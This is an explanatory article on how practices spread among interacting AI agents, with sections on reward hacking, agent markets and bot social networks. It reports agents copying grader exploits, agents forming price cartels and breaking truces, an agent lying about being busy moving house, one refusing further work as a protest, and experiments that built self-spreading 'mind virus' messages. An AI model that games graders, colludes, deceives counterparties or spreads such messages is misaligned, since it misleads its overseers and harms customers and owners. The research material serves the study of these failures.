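Prover-beta sent the organisers bug reports demanding disqualifications, then announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until someone restored integrity. Prover-rho told the public board that the conference was "a sham". Prover-phi suspected that the run was really a test of the agents' alignment, and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several objectors and two of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the grader.

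None of this had any effect, because nobody was reading the feedback channel during the run. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Prover-beta's boycott only removed an honest competitor. An organiser who checked the channel every half hour could have missed the entire episode.

### How many agents each adopter converts

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R. For a practice among agents, R is the average number of further agents that each adopter converts. It is the loop gain of a cascade, counted in agents:

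R = agents each adopter reaches × chance that each of them adopts

A practice grows if each adopter passes it to more than one other agent on average, and dies out if the average is below one. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) express this condition using p, the probability that a contact succeeds. The practice grows when each adopter meets more than 1/p others.

Suppose one of 100 agents finds a quick but wrong way to convert currencies on invoices. It tells three colleagues by private message, and each has a 20% chance of adopting the method and telling three more. R is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the average number of adopters, including the first, is

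1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If the harness puts the method in a library that the other 99 agents all read, about 20 of them adopt it from the first entry alone, although they are no easier to persuade than before.

| Chance that a reader adopts | R with three private messages | Converts from one library entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 20 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 40 |

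Fewer agents adopt the method from later entries, because most readers have already adopted or rejected it. But the first entry is enough to make a practice common that would have died out in private messages. An adopter's proof or code also stays in the library after the agent has moved on to other work, so it can keep spreading the practice with no further effort from that agent.

A library is safer than private messages in one respect, because errors in it are easier to remove. Anyone with permission to delete files could have removed prover-theta's proof in seconds, while a practice that has spread by private message may be stored in the separate memories of dozens of agents.

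The DeepMind totals are not enough to estimate R, the average number of agents each adopter converts. Any outbreak that starts with one case and then ends has an average just below 1, however fast it spread at first. Here, if prover-theta was the only agent to find the flaw independently, 14 adopters account for 13 conversions, or 0.93 each. The totals would also be the same whether 13 agents converted one another in a chain or all 13 read the same library entry. The researchers report that the flaw spread first through the library and later through messages, so both probably happened. The number of adopters rose from 1 to 14 in 27 minutes, which is equivalent to doubling about every seven minutes.

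### Hard problems and scarce honest work

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) derives R for agents that learn from each other's accepted code. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading.

Suppose each agent reads k pieces of accepted code before writing its own, and a small share x of all accepted code is cheating. The chance that an agent sees one cheat is then about kx. If seeing one leads the agent to cheat successfully with probability θ, about kxθ of all attempts end in an accepted cheat. Honest attempts succeed with probability u. The share of cheats in the next round is therefore about kθx ÷ u, so

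R = kθ ÷ u

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and an 80% chance of honest success, R is 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. On harder problems, where honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, R is 1.67. If cheating starts at 2% of accepted code, after three rounds it falls to about 0.5% in the first case and rises to about 9% in the second. The agents are equally likely to copy in both cases, but the harder problems produce less honest work to dilute the cheats. The DeepMind group may have been in the second case at 12:15, when it had already finished the problems it could solve fastest.

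To measure copying, Hu and colleagues first trained two small open models until they cheated on programming tasks. They then gave the cheating models' accepted code to 14 other models as examples of teammates' work on different problems. In a separate test, a cheating agent and a clean one kept their submissions and results in a shared memory. These are the copying rates for some of the models, with the more contagious of the two sources:

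| Model | Three examples | Ten examples | Shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The shared memory also contained the clean agent's own work, which may be why cheating spread less through it. GPT-5.5 seemed immune here except when its first attempt failed and it received the error report. It then cheated 15% of the time with three examples and 25% with ten.

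Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of six agents, with the original cheating model present only at the start. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that a model normally failed at least half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew in some. The comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive from agent to agent. A fresh Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated 83% of the time when shown ten examples from the end of one such chain, compared with 15% when shown ten from the model that had started it. R can therefore rise during an outbreak, and a measurement at the first step may be far too low.

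### One planted cheat among 256 agents

The largest controlled study, published in November, is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade workarounds, so an honest agent had to submit a program that failed the test or report the fault.

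When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents (44%) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents (6%) who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

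Of the agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. No submission carried an "accepted" label. In the networks whose honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

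Most of the first wave must have worked out how to cheat on their own rather than by copying, because 11% of the network's 191 live agents is about 21 agents, and the planted cheat had only six neighbours. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record.

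This also contradicts the assumption in Hu and colleagues' formula that no agent cheats without an example. If 7% of agents cheat unprompted in every round and R is 0.6, the share of agents that cheat settles near 0.07 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 17.5% instead of falling to zero.

None of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated, and they made up a third of the agents in the network experiment. A practice that spreads through a group on one task may not spread on another, so neither 30% nor 0% is a general rate for groups of this size.

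Vaid's results also help explain why DeepMind's objectors failed. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In DeepMind's run, the grader accepted each false proof immediately, so every protest came after the proof had been accepted. Warnings worked better in the unlabelled networks, where they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

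### Ideas built to spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a kind of spread closer to persuasion. They used a language model to develop "mind viruses", messages that get an agent to adopt an idea or perform an action and then pass the message on. These were deliberate attacks, improved over many trials, so they are a poor guide to how far an accidental error would travel, but they do show what can spread through private contact.

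In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with the idea. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each session, so a message survived only if the agent had written it to a file. When messages demanded an action, the first agent converted 61% of its partners. The next adopters converted 55% if they had saved the message in the file that the harness loads into an agent's instructions, but only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. By the 1/p rule, an adopter that saved the message in the instructions file needs to meet about two other agents to keep it spreading, and one that saved it elsewhere needs to meet about six.

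The poorly placed notes mostly failed to spread because the agent never raised the subject, which happened in 68% of all attempts. The other agent refused in 14%. DeepMind's library published every accepted proof automatically, so spreading did not depend on an agent raising the subject.

The ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a belief in American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the agents' own operating system, yet the message kept spreading just as well. An organiser who searched only for the original wording would have missed the changed version.

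Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them, and some warned agents even talked the other agent out of the idea. Agents with work to do also spread the messages less, mainly because they got distracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them at all. On a simulated social network, the same breeding method failed to produce a successful message, partly because unrelated posts diluted it and partly because the agents trusted posts less. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the more susceptible models.

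### Competition, imitation or access?

DeepMind's agents competed for a shared pool of problems, and each problem left the pool once it was solved. An agent could spend half an hour on an honest proof and lose the problem to a cheating agent. According to Clark, the converts gave this as their reason for switching to cheating. But only 5 of the 14 agents were converts, and the exploiters cheated without hesitating. Cheating also spread among Vaid's agents, which were not competing for a shared pool, so competition may have added converts at DeepMind but isn't necessary for cheating to spread.

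Task assignment can also spread a practice without changing any agent's behavior. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four coding agents based on their past results. Several models in the coordinating role chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder. In such a system, the cheating agent gets more of the work, and its code reaches more readers.

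The evidence that agents imitate their colleagues is mixed. All 84 of Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat when it was recorded as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt. A chat message from the cheating agent recommending its approach made no difference. The agents seem to have responded more to the working code and its label than to the teammate.

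In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that another agent had edited a protected test and, in about half the runs, that it had done so without penalty. None of the three models did the same in 104 runs. When Zhang put three agents on a shared message board, they usually checked each other's claims against the code before acting on them.

Newer models are not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the OpenAI models that cheated more in Vaid's experiments after seeing an accepted cheat. Zhang's agents read a sentence about a violation, while Vaid's saw code that worked. In 74 of Zhang's 104 runs, the instructions also stated that another agent's behaviour did not count as permission. But models do differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

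Access to the shared file best explains the speed, since one entry could reach every agent at once. Agents may even create such a record themselves when nobody has provided one. Clark reports that in mid-2026, OpenAI agents left some 18,000 posts for one another on an outside wiki. But access alone doesn't make an agent cheat, since all 100 of DeepMind's agents could open the library and 24 refused to use the flaw.

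The grader's verdict accounts for much of the rest. Some of DeepMind's agents saw false proofs pass and concluded that the rule against cheating was a bluff. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied a cheat that they knew had been penalised, presumably because the code still showed them how to pass. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and left them in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that read them cheated anyway.

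Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and says that removing rejected cheats from the record still needs testing. DeepMind's swarm could show more directly whether competition causes cheating. If solved problems stayed open to every agent, no agent could lose a problem to another's false proof, so competition of that kind could not explain any cheating that remained.

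## What happens when agents trade with each other?

DeepMind's agents competed for problems to solve, while agents in a market compete for customers and money and can respond to each other's prices and offers. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but a few agents have traded real goods or cryptocurrency, and those trades provide the clearest example of a feedback loop.

### First offers in a simulated market

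*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which language-model agents represent both customers and businesses. The tests had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents search, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents answer questions and send order proposals.

Each customer wants one to three items plus one or two extras, such as live music. The score for a purchase is

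utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If those items cost $12 on average, an $11 order that meets every requirement scores 24 − 11 = 13, while a $9 order from a restaurant without the required live music scores −9. An agent that accepts a cheap offer without checking the requirements can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

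When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With ordinary search, longer lists lowered this total. In the restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

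The agents also preferred whichever proposal arrived first, accepting it 60–100% of the time and almost never taking the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but when choosing among contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a factor of only 4.5.

They warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food or prices, which could start an arms race over speed. But the simulation couldn't produce one, because neither side learned from earlier trades. The related test of search order used three identical businesses, and if the proposals were identical too, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. The percentages would then be weak evidence of whether an agent would wait for a better offer.

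The closest thing to a runaway came from Qwen3-14B, a small model that sometimes bought far too much without comparing offers. The fault was in that one agent, and the sellers did nothing to keep it going. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

### Price wars and price agreements

Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives agents much more time to respond to each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the underlying benchmark, in which one agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete to finish with the most money. They can also email each other.

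Price wars are common in this setting, and some agents try to end them by agreeing on prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on its coordination. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models.

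The next model reversed that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, as rivals undercut it in what it called "penny wars", it considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization". It finished last of the three.

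Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose coordination, but even allowing for that, it did so more than twice as often.

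In the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated busy street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they emailed each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one deal, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when all three agents were buying them at $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

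TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. An agent that joins more truces has more to break, so these counts don't show which model was least trustworthy. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and suggested that the competitors divide the products between them.

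A price war drives prices down step by step, while a price agreement holds them steady at the customers' expense. An agreement may also expose an owner to legal trouble, even if the owner never asked for it. The rate of cartels in the Arena is a poor guide to the rate in actual shops, because an agent that knows its customers are simulated may be more willing to cheat than one with real customers. Fable 5 sometimes reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were only part of the simulation.

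### Which rules make prices fall, rise or settle?

The prices in Sol's deal make a convenient example. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, and each owner pays $1.50 a bottle. Machine A starts at $2.15. Every day, B sets its price in response to A's, and then A responds to B's new price. The outcome depends on the rules:

| Rules | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Each goes one cent below the other | Both fall two cents a day and reach cost on day 33 |
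| The same, but neither goes below $1.60 | Both settle at $1.60 on day 28 |
| Each matches the other | Both stay at $2.15 |
| B goes 3% above A, A goes 1% below B | Both rise about 2% a day, and A reaches about $3.86 after 30 days |
| Each goes halfway between $1.90 and the other's price | Both settle at $1.90 within a few days |

All these rules except the one with a minimum price have the form

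new price = a + b × the other's price

and the loop gain is the product of the two values of b. In the halfway rule, b is 0.5 for each machine, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each day removes three-quarters of the remaining distance from $1.90. In the percentage rule, the gain is 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197, and prices climb as they did for the two booksellers in 2011.

When the gain is exactly 1, the fixed amounts in the pricing rules determine how prices move. If two machines each subtract a cent, their prices fall steadily, even below the $1.50 they pay for the bottle, unless someone has set a minimum price. With matching, if B's price drops to $1.75 by mistake, A copies it, and neither rule will ever raise it again.

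A language-model agent doesn't have to follow a fixed rule. It can promise to keep a price and then break the promise, and whether that pays depends on how the others respond. Suppose three machines share 90 buyers a day who always choose the lowest price and divide evenly when prices are equal. At the agreed $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $19.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14 while the others hold, it sells all 90 bottles and makes

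90 × $0.64 = $57.60

which is $38.10 more than the truce would have paid that day.

If the others match $2.14 the next day, each machine makes $19.20, only 30 cents less than before. The cheat would need 127 days at that price to lose what it gained on the first. If the others instead drop to $1.60 and the cheat has to follow, each machine makes $3 a day, and the cheat's gain disappears on the third day. Cheating is therefore profitable if rivals only match the lower price, while a harsher response protects the agreement but risks a long price war. On a real street, the gain from cheating would be smaller, because not all customers would change machines to save a cent and a machine can run out of bottles.

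### Real goods between colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents sold people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

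The agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000, or about $22 a deal, from more than 500 listed items. The employees brought in the goods and exchanged them, including 19 ping-pong balls that one agent had chosen as a present for itself. Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. On average, participants rated the deals as fair to both sides.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but participants exchanged goods from only one, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence that stronger models get better deals comes mainly from two of the other versions, where each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic also compared 44 items that Opus sold in one of these versions and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64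 more per item on average, which is substantial given that the median price across all four versions was $12.

In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants didn't seem to notice such differences, and they gave the two models' deals almost the same fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the trades they got with Haiku.

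Anthropic reports no runaway interaction in Project Deal. The closest case was a "surprisingly protracted" conversation about a free day out with an employee's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home. The conversation ended in an agreement, and the outing took place. Competing offers for a lab-grown ruby also raised its price from $60 to $65, and then the bidding stopped.

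The design probably helped. The channel picked agents at random to take turns, so a message did not automatically trigger an answer. A deal also gave each negotiation a clear end, which the overnight talk between Claudius and its manager lacked. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The participants were colleagues trading things from their closets, and at least one told his agent to be nice. A market between companies could remove most of these advantages.

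### Thirteen tokens in 28 minutes

Agents have also created cryptocurrency tokens when other agents prompted them to. These are often memecoins, which people make cheaply as a joke or to speculate on. Clanker, a bot on the social network Farcaster, creates a token when someone asks for one in a post. Its developers launched it on 8 November 2024 on Base, a network that publicly records every transaction.

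That same evening, a person asked Aether, another Farcaster agent, to think up a token and have Clanker make it. The result was Luminous (LUM), whose total market value later exceeded $10 million, according to The Defiant's *Clanker gives rise to AI memecoin boom on Base*. The next launches seem to have come from a conversation between the two bots rather than from a human request.

The Farcaster user ting accidentally started that conversation and reconstructed it, with times and token addresses, in the post *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*. The bots began replying to each other after ting shared an exchange in which they disagreed about collaboration, and they produced more than 100 posts. Aether told Clanker that it was a paradox and tried several times to end the conversation. Clanker said that it existed only to launch tokens, but also asked whether there was more to life.

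A token called PARADOX appeared at 01:10:17 UTC on 9 November, after about 71 posts. Eight more followed between 01:18:01 and 01:24:41, including WISDOM, KOANS and PURPOSE, and another four between 01:35:25 and 01:38:25. In total, 13 tokens appeared in 28 minutes, with one every 57 seconds in the fastest stretch. Aether asked for at least three more, which Clanker did not make. This looks like the reply loop between Ann's and Ben's mail programs, except that some of the replies created something people could buy.

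The transaction record supports at least the start of this account. DexPaprika's *PARADOX/WETH Pool*, a page of blockchain data, shows that PARADOX's trading pool was created in block 22,162,635. Base adds a block every two seconds, so counting from its first block dates this one to 01:10:17 UTC, the exact time in ting's post. Anyone can check the other tokens in the same way using the addresses in the post, although it gives two different addresses for the last one, TREASURY.

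A blockchain record can't show what prompted a launch, however. The evidence for that is the public thread and ting's account of it. According to ting, Aether's creator didn't know about the launches until later, and someone had to shut Clanker down to stop the loop. This account is the only evidence of the shutdown. Ting also held small amounts of CLANKER and LUM and accepted 100 tokens of another currency from Aether for writing the history, so had some interest in making the episode sound remarkable.

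Clanker could have shortened the episode by limiting each account to three launches a day. Aether would have reached that limit at 01:18:01, less than eight minutes after PARADOX appeared. Shutting down the bot could prevent further launches but not undo earlier ones. On 3 November 2026, the PARADOX pool still held about $10,900, with two trades totaling ten cents in the previous day.

### Grok gets a wallet

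In March 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began interacting in a similar way on X with Bankrbot, which lets users create tokens by posting. When a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token, it proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created the token with Clanker's software. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) counts 17 tokens created this way.

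The exchange between Grok and Bankrbot was much less of a loop than the one between Aether and Clanker, because people kept restarting it. Users hoping to profit from Grok's name prompted the 16 later launches through many separate requests. At the time of the first launch, Bankrbot required an account to hold 5 million Bankr tokens before it could create a new token, and someone sent them to the wallet Bankrbot had made for Grok. The 17 launches therefore don't show that the two bots would have continued alone.

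It isn't entirely clear that Grok ordered the first token. The Block describes Bankrbot acting on Grok's suggestion, whereas Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user deployed the token through Bankr. The Block's version fits better with Bankr's next step, which was to stop its bot from responding to Grok.

DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days, and Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees as the token's creator. According to Peaster, a user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ether of those fees on the day of the launch. Bankr's cofounder, who uses the name Deployer, then announced the cut-off and told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". Bankr gave the safety of the money as its reason, and doesn't seem to have worried about the number of tokens.

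The Block reports, using blockchain data from Dune, that the wallet collected more than half a million dollars in fees. It gives the creator's share as 0.25% of swap fees, which presumably means 0.25% of the amount traded. Peaster reports $25 million in trading on a single day, which would bring in $62,500 at that rate. Half a million dollars in about a week is therefore plausible.

Bankr stopped Grok from giving Bankrbot further instructions and needed no help from xAI to do so. But the fees kept coming because people continued to trade the existing tokens.

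## What happens when automated accounts reply to each other on social media?

Aether and Clanker, the bots behind the 13 tokens, were openly automated, so anyone could see that their thread was between two programs. Other accounts that automatically reply to people's posts pass for human. To count bot-to-bot threads on a site such as X or Reddit, researchers have to correctly identify both accounts as bots.

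### Two chances to be wrong

La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, prompted language models to sort Twitter accounts into bots and people. On Twibot-20, the newest of three datasets, the language-model detector caught 61.5% of the bots, and 72.9% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On Cresci-2017 it missed more than half of the bots but was still 81% accurate, because most of the accounts were human. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did about as well as chance on Twibot-20.

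The Twibot-20 figures imply that the detector also flagged about 26.8% of the human accounts. If its mistakes on the two accounts in a thread are independent, it flags both sides in

0.615² ≈ 38% of threads between two bots, and 0.268² ≈ 7% of threads between two people.

As with loop detectors, false alarms matter more when the real cases are rare. If 1 thread in 100 is between two bots and the rest are between people, only about 5% of the threads in which both accounts are flagged as bots are actually between bots, so a survey that relied on these flags would mostly count conversations between people. These collections also date from 2020 or earlier, and bots that run on current models may be harder to spot.

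This problem doesn't arise with openly automated accounts, such as Aether and Clanker on Farcaster or Grok and Bankrbot on X. The exchanges between these two pairs are documented well enough to show how such threads start and end, but two cases can't show how common such threads are.

A site can also ask an account whether it is automated. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that Wikipedia editors asked an agent called Tom on its talk page whether a person was behind it, and the site blocked it. Tom's blog admits that Tom is a bot but objects that Wikipedia's rules assume a person who can answer for the edits. Questioning accounts one by one takes volunteers' time, and a bot could lie to avoid detection.

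### A network for agents only

Only agents are supposed to post on Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, so there should be no need to identify which accounts are automated. The site works like Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes. An owner installs Moltbook's instructions on an OpenClaw agent, and the agent's heartbeat then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then moves on.

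Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents, and a screenshot of its homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million. But the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected and counted only about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that only 184,909 agents posted or commented between the launch and 6 October.

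Zerhoudi and colleagues used public profiles and reached a very different conclusion about the owners. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight to exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had no bio and the default picture, and the median account had no followers, as we would expect if people had opened them only to register agents. Wiz's figure is better evidence about the registered total because it came from the site's own database, but it doesn't show how many people ran the agents that posted.

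### Why most posts got no answer

In Moltbook's first days, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). In collections that ran to later dates, most posts had none. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts up to 9 March had no comment, and the figure was 72% in a separate collection that ran to 29 March. De Marzo and colleagues' count to early October, which leaves out threads flooded by spam, works out at 56%.

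The March collection comes from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026), which found that 62.8% of the posts were short commands to create or claim cryptocurrency tokens, such as 100 units of a token called CLAW. A program outside Moltbook read the commands and credited the tokens, so nobody needed to reply, and only 8.2% of these posts received a comment. Of the posts in ordinary language, 61.3% received a comment, so about 39% went unanswered, compared with 72% of all posts in the collection.

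Zerhoudi and colleagues link the rise in posts without comments to a change in the checklist. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the recommended gap between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% in the week before the change to 32.0% in the week after, because agents wrote posts faster than others commented on them. However, token commands also surged in the week after the change and made up 96% of posts on 9 February, so they probably explain much of the fall.

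### Why the threads stayed short

Posts that got comments rarely led to a conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of commented threads, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. The median time to the first comment was 55 seconds.

A reply loop can't grow under these conditions. In the first days, each comment drew an average of 0.07 replies. If that rate held at every level, 100 comments would lead to 7 replies, those would lead to about half a reply, and the total would be

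100 ÷ (1 − 0.07) ≈ 108.

For a thread to sustain itself, each comment would have to draw about one reply on average, roughly 14 times as many.

The busiest discussions had only slightly more back-and-forth. Among those with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically three comments. Their fitted curves imply that a discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 1.3 times as deep but more than 12 times as wide, since new comments mostly reply directly to the original post.

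Moltbook's checklist is the most likely reason. In the email and Discord loops described earlier, each message triggered a response from the other side. On Moltbook, a timer usually triggered the agent, and for the first weeks the checklist had no step for reading replies to an agent's own posts. A mention could wake an agent immediately, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of first contacts between agents came through mentions. Moltbook later made answering comments the top priority. De Marzo and colleagues' figures combine the months before and after that change, so they don't show how much it helped.

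Researchers disagree about whether the comments had any substance. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates and found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. The program classified only 0.01% as disagreement. Ayan compared embeddings and found that comments were closer in meaning to the posts they answered (an average similarity of 0.182) than to random posts (0.117). Both results can be right, since a comment can be on topic without arguing for or against anything. But 0.182 is low, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found more rephrasing and more unrelated replies further down the threads.

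### The longest threads were floods

The very large threads came from a few accounts posting repeatedly. De Marzo and colleagues classed a post as flooded if fewer than half the comments in its thread were unique or fewer than a fifth came from different authors. They found 33,578 flooded posts, which made up 0.8% of all posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half the total. Many had suspiciously round counts, such as 505 or 1,005 comments.

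Li traced one flood of comments to four accounts that wrote 32.4% of those in his early sample, nearly all on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. This suggests one script working through a list, although the comments varied more than ordinary ones. After 5 February, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%.

This is closer to the single agent that filled ClawPrint with comments than to Ann's and Ben's mail programs, since an agent can flood a site even if nobody replies. On Moltbook, only about 3% of the links between agents ran in both directions. In a collection of 6.7 million comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the deepest chain of replies had 47 levels.

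Agents on Moltbook typically wrote too much and read too little of what others wrote. Most posts got no comments or a few that nobody followed up, while a handful of accounts produced a very large share of the traffic. Runaway threads, in which agents kept replying to each other, were rare, so limiting each account's activity would help more than limiting thread length. When Moltbook capped new agents' comments on 8 February, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4.

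### Can posting times reveal a person?

Owners could always tell their agents what to post. For a while, outsiders could too, because the exposed database let anyone post as any agent, as Li recounts from an investigation by the news site 404 Media. Li tried to separate human prompting from timer-driven posting by looking at when each account posted. An agent on a timer should post at even intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments breaks the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

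CV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

Some simple invented cases show where the test works and where it doesn't:

| Posting pattern | CV | Li's class |
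| --- | --- | --- |
| A timer posts every 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person posts at 8 o'clock every morning | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes every 4 hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.7 | Unclear |
| A timer posts every 4 hours for 4 days, then every 30 minutes for 5 days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| A timer posts every 4 hours, with one 48-hour gap among 21 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

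The third case follows from a general rule. An agent that posts with probability *p* each time it wakes has a CV of √(1 − *p*). It therefore counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits, but Moltbook's checklist left posting optional.

The last two cases resemble events in Li's two-week sample. Moltbook changed its timer on 5 February, and it was offline for about 44 hours from 1 February while it dealt with the exposed database. Unless the calculation allows for both events, it will classify some agents with regular timing as human-influenced.

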